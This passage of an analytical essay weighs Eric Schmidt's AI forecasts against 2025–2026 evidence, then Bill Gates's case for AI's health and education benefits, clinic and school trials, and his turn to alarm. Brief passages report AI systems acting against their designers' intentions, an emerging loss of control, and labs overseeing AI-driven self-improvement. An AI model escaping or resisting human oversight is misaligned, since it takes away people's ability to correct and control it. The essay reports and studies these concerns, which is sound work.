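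In April 2025 Schmidt thought the laboratories were at the second step. He cited claims from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that models were generating 10 to 20 per cent of the code in their research programmes, and said, "That's called recursive self improvement." People were still directing nearly all of that work. *AI won't need to take orders from humans soon* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that he used the same term in the talk for a cycle in which AI proposes biological experiments and a robotic laboratory carries them out, with no human involved. He also said that computers "don't have to listen to us anymore", and that scientists were in charge with AI helping them, "which is the correct order". Because he used one term for several very different amounts of human control, his later statements are hard to test.

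### San Francisco's dates and Schmidt's

In that first talk, Schmidt mostly spoke for other people. He said "we believe, as an industry" about the programmers, and he introduced superintelligence as a theory. But he gave the AGI forecast as his own and told the audience that AI was underhyped, which would be odd if he thought the forecast was probably wrong.

Schmidt soon began to give his own dates separately from the industry's. In July 2025 he said that many people building AI expected it to transform the world in about three years, while he expected it to take about six, according to the RAISE Summit, the conference where he was speaking. He was also the guest on Diamandis's podcast that month, as The Singju Post's *Ex-Google CEO* (2025) confirms. The answer on the podcast to a question about when digital superintelligence would arrive was "within 10 years" (Moonshots (2025)). At Harvard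 in December he said that people in San Francisco expected AI to start learning on its own in two years. "If you ask me, I double that to four years," he added, according to The Sociable's *'I Hope AI Becomes a Religion Because I Benefit'*.

The date in the San Francisco consensus, as Schmidt described it, moved as well. In April 2025 he put superintelligence as late as 2031, but by July his account of it had the world changing by about 2028. In March 2026 he said people in San Francisco expected a "superintelligence moment" in two to three years, which again means 2028 or early 2029. The comparison is rough because these are slightly different events. Forecasts of human-level AI have often stayed the same number of years away as time passed, but this one has stayed near 2028 since July 2025.

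Schmidt was less consistent about what superintelligence would require. In April 2025 he said the consensus expected it "just based on scaling", meaning more chips, data and electricity. In November a speaker who was almost certainly Schmidt told Moonshots (2025) that real superintelligence would probably need "another algorithmic breakthrough". If that is right, the date depends on when someone makes that breakthrough, which nobody can predict from the number of data centres under construction. Less than a month later, at Harvard, he again described how more data, electricity and chips produce new abilities "one after the other" (The Harvard Crimson).

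### The article with Selina Xu

In an August 2025 New York Times article, Schmidt and his colleague Selina Xu criticised Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI. They thought it was uncertain how soon anyone would achieve it. They worried that the industry was alienating the public and neglecting the AI that already existed, while China concentrated on using it.

The article mostly addresses a different question from his remarks four months earlier, though it can look like a retraction of them. The consensus is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, and the article is about what companies should do in the meantime. Someone can accept the forecast and still criticize companies for neglecting present work. The article also fits the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* that called for America to compete with China in robots, drones and chips without racing to build a superintelligence.

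The fit is imperfect. If self-improving AI were going to far surpass everything else by 2031, Silicon Valley would be right to fixate on it, and a country's lead in using ordinary chatbots in 2025 would hardly matter. The article makes more sense if Schmidt gave considerable weight to the possibility that the consensus was wrong, or at least too early.

Schmidt repeatedly contrasted America with China. In December he said at Harvard that China was better at putting AI into everyday products and less focused on superintelligence, and that the two countries seemed to be "pursuing different paths". At the Abundance Summit in March, he said that America was much more centred on AGI and superintelligence, "which is fine". He did not explain why he no longer objected to that focus.

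### Programmers after a year

By April 2026, AI had not replaced the vast majority of programmers. Schmidt himself said in March that programmers were turning into directors of programming systems, and that the very best would become more valuable because the systems "need to be controlled by humans at the moment". He saw effects on jobs in software and some customer service, but "not across the board".

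The forecast is more accurate if read as a claim about code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic sells a coding tool. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. In February 2026 he said this had come true at Anthropic but not overall, and that people had read too much into it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi wrote that the prediction "was still clearly wrong". Schmidt's prediction was bolder, because a company can have AI write most of its code and still keep its programmers.

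At the Abundance Summit, Schmidt described a programmer at a start-up who writes down what he wants, adds a test for whether the program works, and starts the AI at seven in the evening. It finishes at about four in the morning. Schmidt thought he would have needed ten programmers and six months to do the same work at Google.

That would be roughly 9,600 hours of human work. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February, was about 12 hours, so Schmidt's example was about 800 times longer. Schmidt's example and METR's estimate could both be right, because a model sometimes succeeds at tasks far longer than those it can complete half the time, and a precise test makes a long task much easier. Schmidt may also have been exaggerating, or the ten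 programmers at Google may have spent much of the six months on meetings and other work besides programming.

METR's measurements are impressive even without the anecdote. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at one hour, so the length of task AI could complete had grown about twelvefold in a year. METR then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring beyond 16 hours, so it cannot easily tell whether progress has since become faster.

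### Mathematicians after a year

Schmidt's forecast about mathematics was much more accurate. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems, many close to research level, compiled by Epoch AI. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Schmidt's deadline was April 2026, so it was at most a few months too early.

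In December 2025 he had repeated the forecast more cautiously, telling Harvard that "many people believe" there would be AI mathematicians within a year. Ten months later, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to decide how many of the manuscripts are interesting. Test scores measure little of a mathematician's ability to choose problems worth solving, which is a large part of the job.

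This is good evidence for the first step of the San Francisco argument. AI improved quickly at programming and mathematics, and for roughly the reason Schmidt gave.

### How much research the machines do

The evidence for the later steps comes mostly from the laboratories themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed someone to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone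 on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Google made a similar claim in November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that AI models were increasingly helping to develop their successors, and that this explained the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models. He said that people would keep overseeing the process because of concerns about losing control (Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He was explaining Google's recovery against its competitors, so he had a commercial reason to make the models' contribution sound impressive.

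Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had been more guarded than Kavukcuoglu. He said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that "we are pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI improving itself in a full loop without people. He also described agents working alongside Google's researchers on various parts of a model. His assessment does not contradict Kavukcuoglu's, which was about research that people direct.

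None of this shows how much faster research has become. A little arithmetic, which is the author's own, helps to connect the two. If AI saves a share *t* of researchers' time and they use the rest as before, research goes

1 / (1 − *t*)

times as fast. Suppose that researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code (an invented figure) and AI does 80 per cent of that instantly. Then *t* is 0.32, and research goes about 1.5 times as fast. A laboratory could therefore have AI write most of its code without coming close to doubling its pace. The 10 to 20 per cent that Schmidt cited in April 2025 would have made a laboratory at most 1.25 times as fast, even if its researchers had done nothing but write code.

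This fits Anthropic's September 2026 finding of no sustained twofold speed-up. METR later estimated the company's speed-up at about twofold, but with a plausible range starting at 1.3 times. The sceptical writer Ramez Naam went further in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

People in San Francisco who expect self-improving AI can use the same arithmetic to reply. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.6 takes research from 2 to 2.5 times its old speed, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes it from 10 times to 100. Nearly all of the acceleration comes at the end, so its absence in 2026 is weak evidence that it will never come. Sceptics can answer that the last tenth of the work is probably the hardest to hand over, since it includes deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The formula also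 leaves out research that nobody would have had time to do without AI, which could make the true speed-up larger.

### The predictions so far

| What Schmidt said | Deadline | Evidence by December 2026 | Source of the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI programmers replace the vast majority of programmers (April 2025) | April 2026 | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, but people still direct the work | Anthropic, self-reported | Wrong about programmers, much closer about code |
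| AI equals the best graduate students in mathematics (April 2025) | April 2026 | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026 | Epoch AI's benchmark | Right, or a few months early |
| AI generates its own "scaffolding", the software that organises a model's work (July 2025) | End of 2025 | No agreed test of what would count | None | Too vague to score |
| "Many people believe" AI mathematicians will exist within a year (December 2025) | December 2026 | 722 manuscripts from one model | OpenAI, self-reported | Largely right |
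| Agents "take over everything this year" (March 2026) | End of 2026 | Models can do tasks of 16 hours or more about half the time | METR, independent | Wrong if he meant it literally |
| AI learns on its own, without people directing it, in two years (San Francisco) or four (Schmidt) (December 2025) | December 2027 or December 2029 | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research under supervision; Google keeps human oversight | Anthropic and Google, self-reported | Not due |
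| AGI, as smart as the smartest person in each field (April 2025) | April 2028 to April 2030 | Excellent results in mathematics and software, little evidence about artists or politicians | Mixed | Not due |
| Superintelligence (April 2025) | April 2031 | None yet | None | Not due |

Schmidt's predictions were most accurate for tasks where a computer can check the answers, and least accurate about what employers would do. That is some reason to take his technical predictions seriously and to be more doubtful of his predictions about how quickly the rest of the world will change. It is too early to score his most important predictions.

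Many experts expect a much slower course. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Schmidt's definition is even stricter, yet his date is about twenty years earlier. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so these forecasts give reason to doubt San Francisco's dates but do little to refute them.

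### What Schmidt said in 2026

In March 2026 Schmidt said recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet". He had spent the previous week reviewing research on it and found that the scientists did not agree on how to make it work. Some laboratory tests had succeeded, but only in limited cases that were "kind of demos". He said the real thing would be a system that he could tell to start, learn everything, discover things and report what it had learned, but "that query doesn't work yet".

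Schmidt called the prospect interesting and terrifying. He also said that no government or single company could stop or control AI development, which is hard to reconcile with a paper in which governments stop or control each other's AI development. When Diamandis asked about safety, Schmidt said it might take a tragedy, such as a biological attack made possible by AI, to bring the leaders of America and China together. He hoped the tragedy would be small and stressed that he was describing what would happen, not recommending it. He was predicting that governments would learn by trial and error, which Bostrom had warned against relying on.

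In July Schmidt signed a much milder statement. Sunil (2026) reports in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* that more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They said this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and they wanted economists and governments to start preparing. Yann LeCun also signed, though he doubts that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence. As with the extinction statement, readers therefore can't infer much about a person's forecast from their signature.

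That autumn Schmidt talked to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund at Norges Bank, on episode 294 of the fund's podcast, In Good Company. Much of the press coverage concerned office work. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) reported his guess that a company with 10,000 employees had "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", mostly those who plan, coordinate and pass information around. One of his friends had recently dismissed a fifth of his staff. That is far less than the vast majority he had predicted for programmers eighteen months before. He also denied that AI was merely a bubble and pointed to Anthropic's fast-growing revenue (Hindustan Times' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI could leave companies needing*).

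He had a financial interest in that revenue. Fore reported that Schmidt owned roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic, a stake that would be worth $20 billion if the company reached the $2 trillion valuation it wanted for its stock market debut. He had also started a data-centre company, and he told the Abundance Summit that he favoured putting data centres in space because "I'm part owner of a rocket company". He stands to gain if investors believe in the San Francisco consensus, which is a good reason to prefer measurements to his impressions. However, this does not explain why he kept giving longer timelines than that consensus.

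According to Hohmann's newsletter article *Why are tech oligarchs silently prepping for 'AI apocalypse'?*, Schmidt said in an interview with the investment firm Blackstone that Silicon Valley insiders thought superintelligence could arrive within two years. The article also hints at a plan for depopulation, so its account deserves some caution, but the predicted date matches what Schmidt had said in March.

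On 29 November a user of X posted a much more dramatic remark, which Mark (2026) reproduced the same day in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*. Schmidt is supposed to have said that recursive self-improvement was making AI more intelligent at a rate "so shocking, I can't keep up with it", and that "it's occurring now, this month." Neither the post nor Mark's article gives the place or date of the remark, and the last quoted sentence breaks off halfway. He may have been describing what people in San Francisco believed, as he often had before.

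If the quotation is accurate and the opinion was Schmidt's own, whether it is true depends on how much human direction he had in mind. Under his March 2026 standard, a system would have to learn and make discoveries after a single instruction. Google's two chiefs did not claim anything like that, and Anthropic and OpenAI still described people as supervising the work or setting its priorities. His April 2025 standard required only that models write a tenth of the code. Self-improvement in that sense had been under way for at least nineteen months, and nothing special had begun in November.

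The remark is most plausible as a claim about speed. Laboratories were quickly handing research over to AI, but METR's estimate allows for either a modest or a large acceleration at Anthropic, and being unable to keep up with the news does not measure its pace. Schmidt sounded astonished in the words attributed to him, but he did not repeat his advice about unplugging such systems, which Confino had reported in December 2024.

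## 2023 to 2026: health and development benefits in Gates's weighing

Schmidt mostly talks about how capable AI will become, while Gates is more interested in what it could do for people who rarely see a doctor. Before he discussed any of AI's dangers in his March 2023 essay, Gates brought up the roughly five million young children who die each year. He said it was hard to imagine a better use for AI than saving them.

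Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly six million health workers, according to News Ghana's *Gates Foundation Warns Child Mortality Rising as Global Health Progress Reverses*. An AI adviser that couldn't improve on the specialists in a Boston hospital could still help in a clinic where one worker with three years' training sees every patient and has nobody else to ask. The same holds for a school without enough teachers or a farmer who has never met an agronomist. If Gates is right about this, the people who have least now will gain most from AI, which is why he gives the benefits so much weight.

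He doesn't expect companies to deliver those benefits unaided. In the Gates Foundation's annual Goalkeepers Report, quoted in allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), he wrote that "left to the market alone" the best tools will go first to whoever can pay most. A company can earn more by saving a New York law firm an hour than by helping a poor farmer save her crop, even though the farmer gains far more. One result is that AI tools work less well in some languages. Speech recognition has a failure rate below 6 per cent in English but over ten times that in Yoruba, which is widely spoken in West Africa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026).

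### What the foundation has paid for

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. The work began in Rwanda, where OpenAI and the foundation together committed $50 million to train health workers, according to The Korea Times' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality, pledges $1 bil. for access* (2026). The foundation has also paid for research on whether such tools work.

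In mid-September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. About $400 million will go to education, including AI tutors and tools for teachers, some of them in American classrooms. Another $400 million will go to health, including advice for clinic staff and drug and vaccine discovery. About $100 million each will go to farming advice suited to a smallholder's own soil and weather, and to basics such as data in languages that AI handles badly.

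That is roughly $500 million a year, less than 6 per cent of the $9 billion annual payout reported in THISDAY's *Global Health at Risk, Yet Recoverable* (2026). Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, expects the sum to grow, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026).

Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, observed that the foundation concentrates more on spreading AI's benefits than on funding safeguards. This is a slightly odd choice for Gates, who signed the extinction statement, because his argument about markets also applies to safety. Customers pay for a model that does their work, but few will pay extra to lower a risk that everyone shares. Gates could fairly answer that his staff know much more about clinics than about controlling a superintelligence.

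The Chronicle of Philanthropy raised a different complaint, that many of the generative AI tools the foundation promotes are still largely untested. Researchers have now tested a few of them fairly carefully.

### Four trials

Two of the trials took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) then tested how nearly the same tool affected patients' recovery. The other two trials were in Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers in Kano received a second opinion from AI. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025),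 secondary school students received an AI tutor.

| Trial | Who took part | What the researchers measured | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | Errors that doctors found in the notes of 5,666 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | OpenAI |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; no significant difference | Gates Foundation |
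| Abaluck and colleagues | 660 patients, 2 clinics; 491 in the blinded ratings | Care plans, judged by a doctor who examined the same patient and by laboratory tests | Little or no improvement | Gates Foundation and World Bank |
| De Simone and colleagues | 1,328 students, 9 schools; 759 took the final test | A test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills | 0.31 standard deviations higher | Mastercard Foundation |

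### Better notes and healthier patients

At Penda, OpenAI's model GPT-4o checks a clinician's notes as they type up each visit. A green mark means no concerns, yellow offers advice, and red shows a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. Both Penda trials randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. During the first month of the earlier trial, clinicians often read the red warnings and changed nothing. Managers then coached them and told them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the tool's effect grew.

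Treatment errors fell by about one for every 14 visits. But most people who visit a clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes down. When Penda rang patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Agweyu and colleagues therefore counted treatment failures, such as a patient who came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis. The raw figures slightly favoured the clinicians without AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be between 13 fewer and one more. However, independent doctors rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better than the other group's.

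Only six patients died during that trial. The researchers sized it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they report that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. So nobody can yet tell from these trials whether the tool saves lives. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician who says that without the tool she would have missed a child's diagnosis and sent the child home. She may well be right, and a few such cases among nearly 10,000 patients would hardly change the averages.

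The Kano trial suggests why better notes may not mean better care. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan and revised it after reading the AI's comments. A doctor then separately examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who read only the paperwork preferred the plans revised with AI, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

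The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But they were only slightly better than chance at telling which suggestions brought them closer to the doctor's plan. With AI they ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the two clinics were better staffed than most in Nigeria. Still, the doctors who counted errors for Korom and colleagues also worked from notes, so some of the improvement they found may have been in the notes rather than the care. The foundation deserves credit for paying for the two clinic trials with the less flattering results.

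The result in schools looks stronger. Students in Benin City worked in pairs with Microsoft's free Copilot in up to twelve 90-minute after-school sessions, supervised by a teacher. On the English questions alone, they gained about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past about nine classmates. They also did better on the school's own English exam.

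However, the other students got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of up to 18 more hours of English. More than two-fifths of the students also missed the final test, although the gain remained when the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers also mention a trial in Türkiye in which students who relied on a chatbot for answers learned less in the long run. Gates had raised the same concern about homework in July 2023.

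### The price of a year's delay

Suppose AI would save many children, and governments delay it by a year to make it safer. The following calculation is the author's own, and only the number of deaths is a real estimate. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, the latest year in the United Nations estimates in UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026).

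If AI would prevent 5 per cent of these deaths, a year's delay costs 4.9 million × 0.05 = 245,000 lives. Now set against this an event that kills a billion people, the scale of disaster Gates has said AI makes possible. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of that event by more than

245,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0245 per cent,

or about one in 4,100. The result depends directly on the assumed 5 per cent, which no trial supports or rules out.

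| Share of child deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Reduction in the chance of a billion deaths that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24,500 | 0.00245%, or 1 in 41,000 |
| 1% | 49,000 | 0.0049%, or 1 in 20,000 |
| 5% | 245,000 | 0.0245%, or 1 in 4,100 |
| 20% | 980,000 | 0.098%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The last column concerns how much the delay lowers the risk, which may be very different from how large the risk is. The case for delay is therefore not easy, even though many people who worry about AI put the danger far above one in 1,000. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 1 per cent. If researchers use the year to remove a tenth of that risk, the delay saves an expected one million lives, about four times the number of lives lost to the delay at the assumed 5 per cent. If they remove only a hundredth of it, the delay saves an expected 100,000 lives, fewer than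 it loses. And if careful developers stop while a careless one catches up, the delay may raise the risk as well as hold back the medicine.

The sum leaves out adults whom AI might save and the benefits of better schools and harvests. It also leaves out the generations who would never be born if the disaster were extinction, and anyone who counts them will accept a much longer delay. Children's deaths may also fall for reasons other than AI, in which case waiting would do less harm.

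Gates has seen some benefit in delay as well as loss. On 13 September 2026, just before the foundation announced its $1 billion, he wrote on LinkedIn that slowing the growth of AI would give people "more time to ensure the benefits outweigh the harm", as the Los Angeles Times reported. By then he also thought the harms were arriving before the benefits.

### Which benefits need the best models

A Penda clinic in Nairobi could keep using GPT-4o during a pause in training more powerful models. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answers quickly, which mattered more to busy clinicians than the better reasoning of slower models. Korom and colleagues say the main obstacle in health is now getting clinics to use the models well, rather than the quality of the models. Before Penda had any AI, it added simple automatic reminders to its records system. Together with other efforts to improve care,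 these raised the share of treatment that followed national guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year.

Pausing new models would therefore lead to fewer deaths than the calculation suggests. For example, if existing models could save four-fifths of the lives, delaying the next ones by a year would lead to 49,000 deaths instead of 245,000.

Gates's best answer is the part of the plan that funds new drugs and vaccines. More capable models may help a great deal there, and one good malaria vaccine could save more children than any amount of advice to clinicians. But the benefit that most needs advanced AI also carries one of its worst dangers, because Gates fears that a terrorist could use a model that excels at designing molecules to design a disease.

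His other priorities are to make AI work in every language, build it with local data, train people, and give them affordable access. None of these requires superintelligence. The benefits he describes are therefore a strong reason to spread today's AI quickly, but a much weaker reason to hurry to build more advanced systems. He can consistently favour spreading current AI quickly while slowing the development of more advanced AI.

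### Who gets them

Even existing tools may mostly help people who are already better off. In Benin City, students from richer families gained more from the tutor, perhaps because some poorer students had hardly used a computer. The researchers had to choose schools with computer labs, and power cuts interrupted the lessons even there. Penda's clinics are private and urban, and have kept electronic records since 2017.

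Price is a smaller obstacle than one might expect from Gates's argument about markets. Running GPT-4o cost Penda about four cents a patient, less than the clinics seem to have saved on antibiotics, and Copilot was free. Companies built both for richer customers, and poorer ones got them cheaply afterwards. But the companies did not supply the electricity, computers, records system or weeks of coaching.

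Gates accepts that access may stay unequal, and says that using AI for good "won't happen by accident". He wants the work on languages, local data and training done within 12 to 18 months. People can then check the results, for example by testing whether a model understands Yoruba. He also asks companies to judge their success partly by what AI does for those with the most to gain. It will be harder to hold companies to this request, since he proposes no penalty for ignoring it.

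Funding for ordinary health care may matter more than AI. Suzman told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. The foundation projected that child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time this century, to nearly five million (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Bill Gates decries 'significant reversal in child deaths'*). UNICEF says cheap, proven treatments could prevent most such deaths. If governments delayed AI by a year, they could still save many of the children it might have saved by paying for vaccines, antibiotics and bed nets.

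## August to November 2026: Gates's change of position

For about two and a half years after he called AI's risks manageable, Gates still counted AI among the world's dangers but expected it to turn out well. In February 2024 Fortune reported that he would ask a time traveller whether AI had helped humanity or doomed it. He also dismissed fears of mass unemployment, and imagined machines making all the food while people worked three days a week. That October he listed AI with climate change, nuclear weapons and bioterrorism as dangers nobody should ignore, but he was optimistic about his grandchildren's future, according to Házipatika, a Hungarian site that reported his interview with the Mirror. In February 2025 he told the comedian Jimmy Fallon that within a decade the world would no longer need humans "for most things", The Nightly reported. This prediction was very similar to a forecast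 that alarmed him eighteen months later.

Gates's annual letter of January 2026 was more pessimistic. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) quoted his view that "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic" was a non-government group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon. This was a strong claim, since his best-known warning was about pandemics. He still described misuse and lost jobs as risks "we need to do a better job managing". He wanted people to spend 2026 preparing for them, but by August he had concluded that they were not doing so.

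### Why he stopped relying on precedent

On 26 August 2026 Gates published *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of nearly 6,000 words, on his website (Gates, 2026). He argued that many commentators underestimate AI, partly because they remember its recent mistakes, such as failing to solve a simple Sudoku or count the Rs in "strawberry". He thought researchers were quickly making models more reliable. He also thought that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading", because people have no experience of a technology that spreads quickly or that can think and move like a human.

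In July 2023 such analogies had been his main reason for optimism, and he had expected AI to affect jobs about as much as the personal computer did. But his new essay contrasts AI with personal computers, which took 20 years to change how people worked (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). AI can spread faster because it runs on equipment people already have and takes instructions in ordinary language, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era*. The move from farms to offices took Americans several generations, and the new jobs needed human thinking, much of which AI can do itself.

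If the old analogies are misleading, they support neither optimism nor pessimism, since a technology unlike any other could still turn out well. Gates therefore needed a separate argument that things were going badly. He had one for jobs, which appears in the long extracts an Italian newspaper published in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). In his account, a company replaces some of its staff with AI or robots and cuts its prices. Its competitors have to do the same, and if they don't, start-ups will. The biggest change comes when AI can do a job with almost no errors, because the company no longer needs a person to check the work.

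In the past, workers who lost their jobs could often find work in another industry. Gates told the New York Times that this would be much harder if AI spread through the whole economy at once, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). This is the strongest part of his case, because it explains why displaced workers might not find new jobs as they did before. The argument depends on AI reaching most industries at about the same time, and on people finding few new things they would rather pay a human to do.

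The evidence so far points to a smaller effect than was forecast. Gates wrote that AI had hit office jobs only "modestly" and that unemployment might never reach the 25 per cent of 1933, although he did not expect the job losses to disappear when the economy recovered. Kiến Thức's *Bill Gates thừa nhận kỹ năng lập trình đã lỗi thời* (2026) reports that a Stanford study found no widespread displacement by June 2026. It adds that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed work. Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer people, and the researchers had not shown that AI caused it.

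### Crime, companionship and control

The second group of risks in the essay was misuse. Gates wrote that AI would help even unskilled criminals commit fraud, attack computer systems or design a disease. Thurrott's *Bill Gates Issues a Strident Warning About AI* lists hospitals, banks, water systems and power grids among the targets Gates considered especially vulnerable. He also expected AI to give more power to people who are already powerful, for example by letting governments use deadly force without a human taking part in the decision.

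His view of cybersecurity had changed considerably. In 2023 he had argued against a pause partly because security teams needed the latest tools before criminals exploited the flaws. According to PC Gamer, he had also said that the key thing was for the good guys to have better AIs than the bad guys. In the essay, he reported that the best security experts he knew were scared about the next few years, because attackers were gaining abilities faster than defenders could repair weaknesses. Criminals can use the same models as companies to find flaws. If the experts are right, giving everyone a better model may leave defenders worse off for a while, and his old argument against a pause would then support controlling who gets the model first.

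The third group concerned children and relationships. Gates had few friends as a boy in Seattle, and learned to get on with different kinds of people through hard work and his mother's help. He doubted he would have bothered to learn this if he'd had an AI companion that was always available and never got angry. He also feared that students would learn less, even though they were gaining better means of learning. The study he cited was preliminary and found only that people who used AI more tended to think less critically, so it could not show that AI was the cause.

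Gates wrote little in the essay about loss of control, the danger he had set aside in 2023. He wrote that "AI systems themselves already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend", and that people and institutions would eventually not be the only ones able to do harm with AI. He went further in interviews, telling GeekWire that people in AI had once named five points at which the industry would stop and think: when AI made bioweapons easier to build, made cyberattacks easier, made people emotionally dependent, wiped out large numbers of jobs, or escaped control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said.

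The five are at different stages. The attack on Hugging Face in July is excellent evidence about cyberattacks, but the Stanford figures are weak evidence that AI is eliminating large numbers of jobs. On control, Gates described early signs. He had thought the problem was many years away, but in the recorded interview that GeekWire quoted, he now said "we're seeing lack of control".

### What changed his mind

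Gates said technology had stunned him three times, first with the graphical interface in 1980, then with OpenAI's demonstration in 2022, and again when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he found the tool was in a meaningful sense better at it than he was. "What the hell?" he told the New York Times. In a later interview, he said his skills had become "obsolete" by late 2025, according to El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft cofounder, believes his programming skills became obsolete*.

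Gates had underestimated AI before. When Microsoft first put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019, he told Satya Nadella that Nadella would "burn" the money, according to Windows Central. Three years later, OpenAI passed Gates's biology test far sooner than he expected. In 2026 he seems to have corrected for this repeated mistake, as a forecaster should.

Claude Code can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gates wrote the comparatively hopeful January letter after noticing that his skills were obsolete. The year's security incidents came later. He told Reuters that they were shocking and ought to astonish people, according to Srugim's *ביל גייטס מזהיר*. In a podcast interview released on 11 August, two weeks before Gates published the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, said that developers understood less and less of what was happening inside their systems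 as these became more capable. Gates was struck that such an expert thought people might not be able to control such systems.

Gates told GeekWire that it felt "very unnatural" to think innovation might do more harm than good, but that the more of the essay he wrote, the more he thought "we really need to get our act together".

Gates wrote, "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." On the day of publication, Axios quoted him as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on "the current course and speed". He thought the bad effects, except for those from robots, were imminent, while the good ones were coming more slowly.

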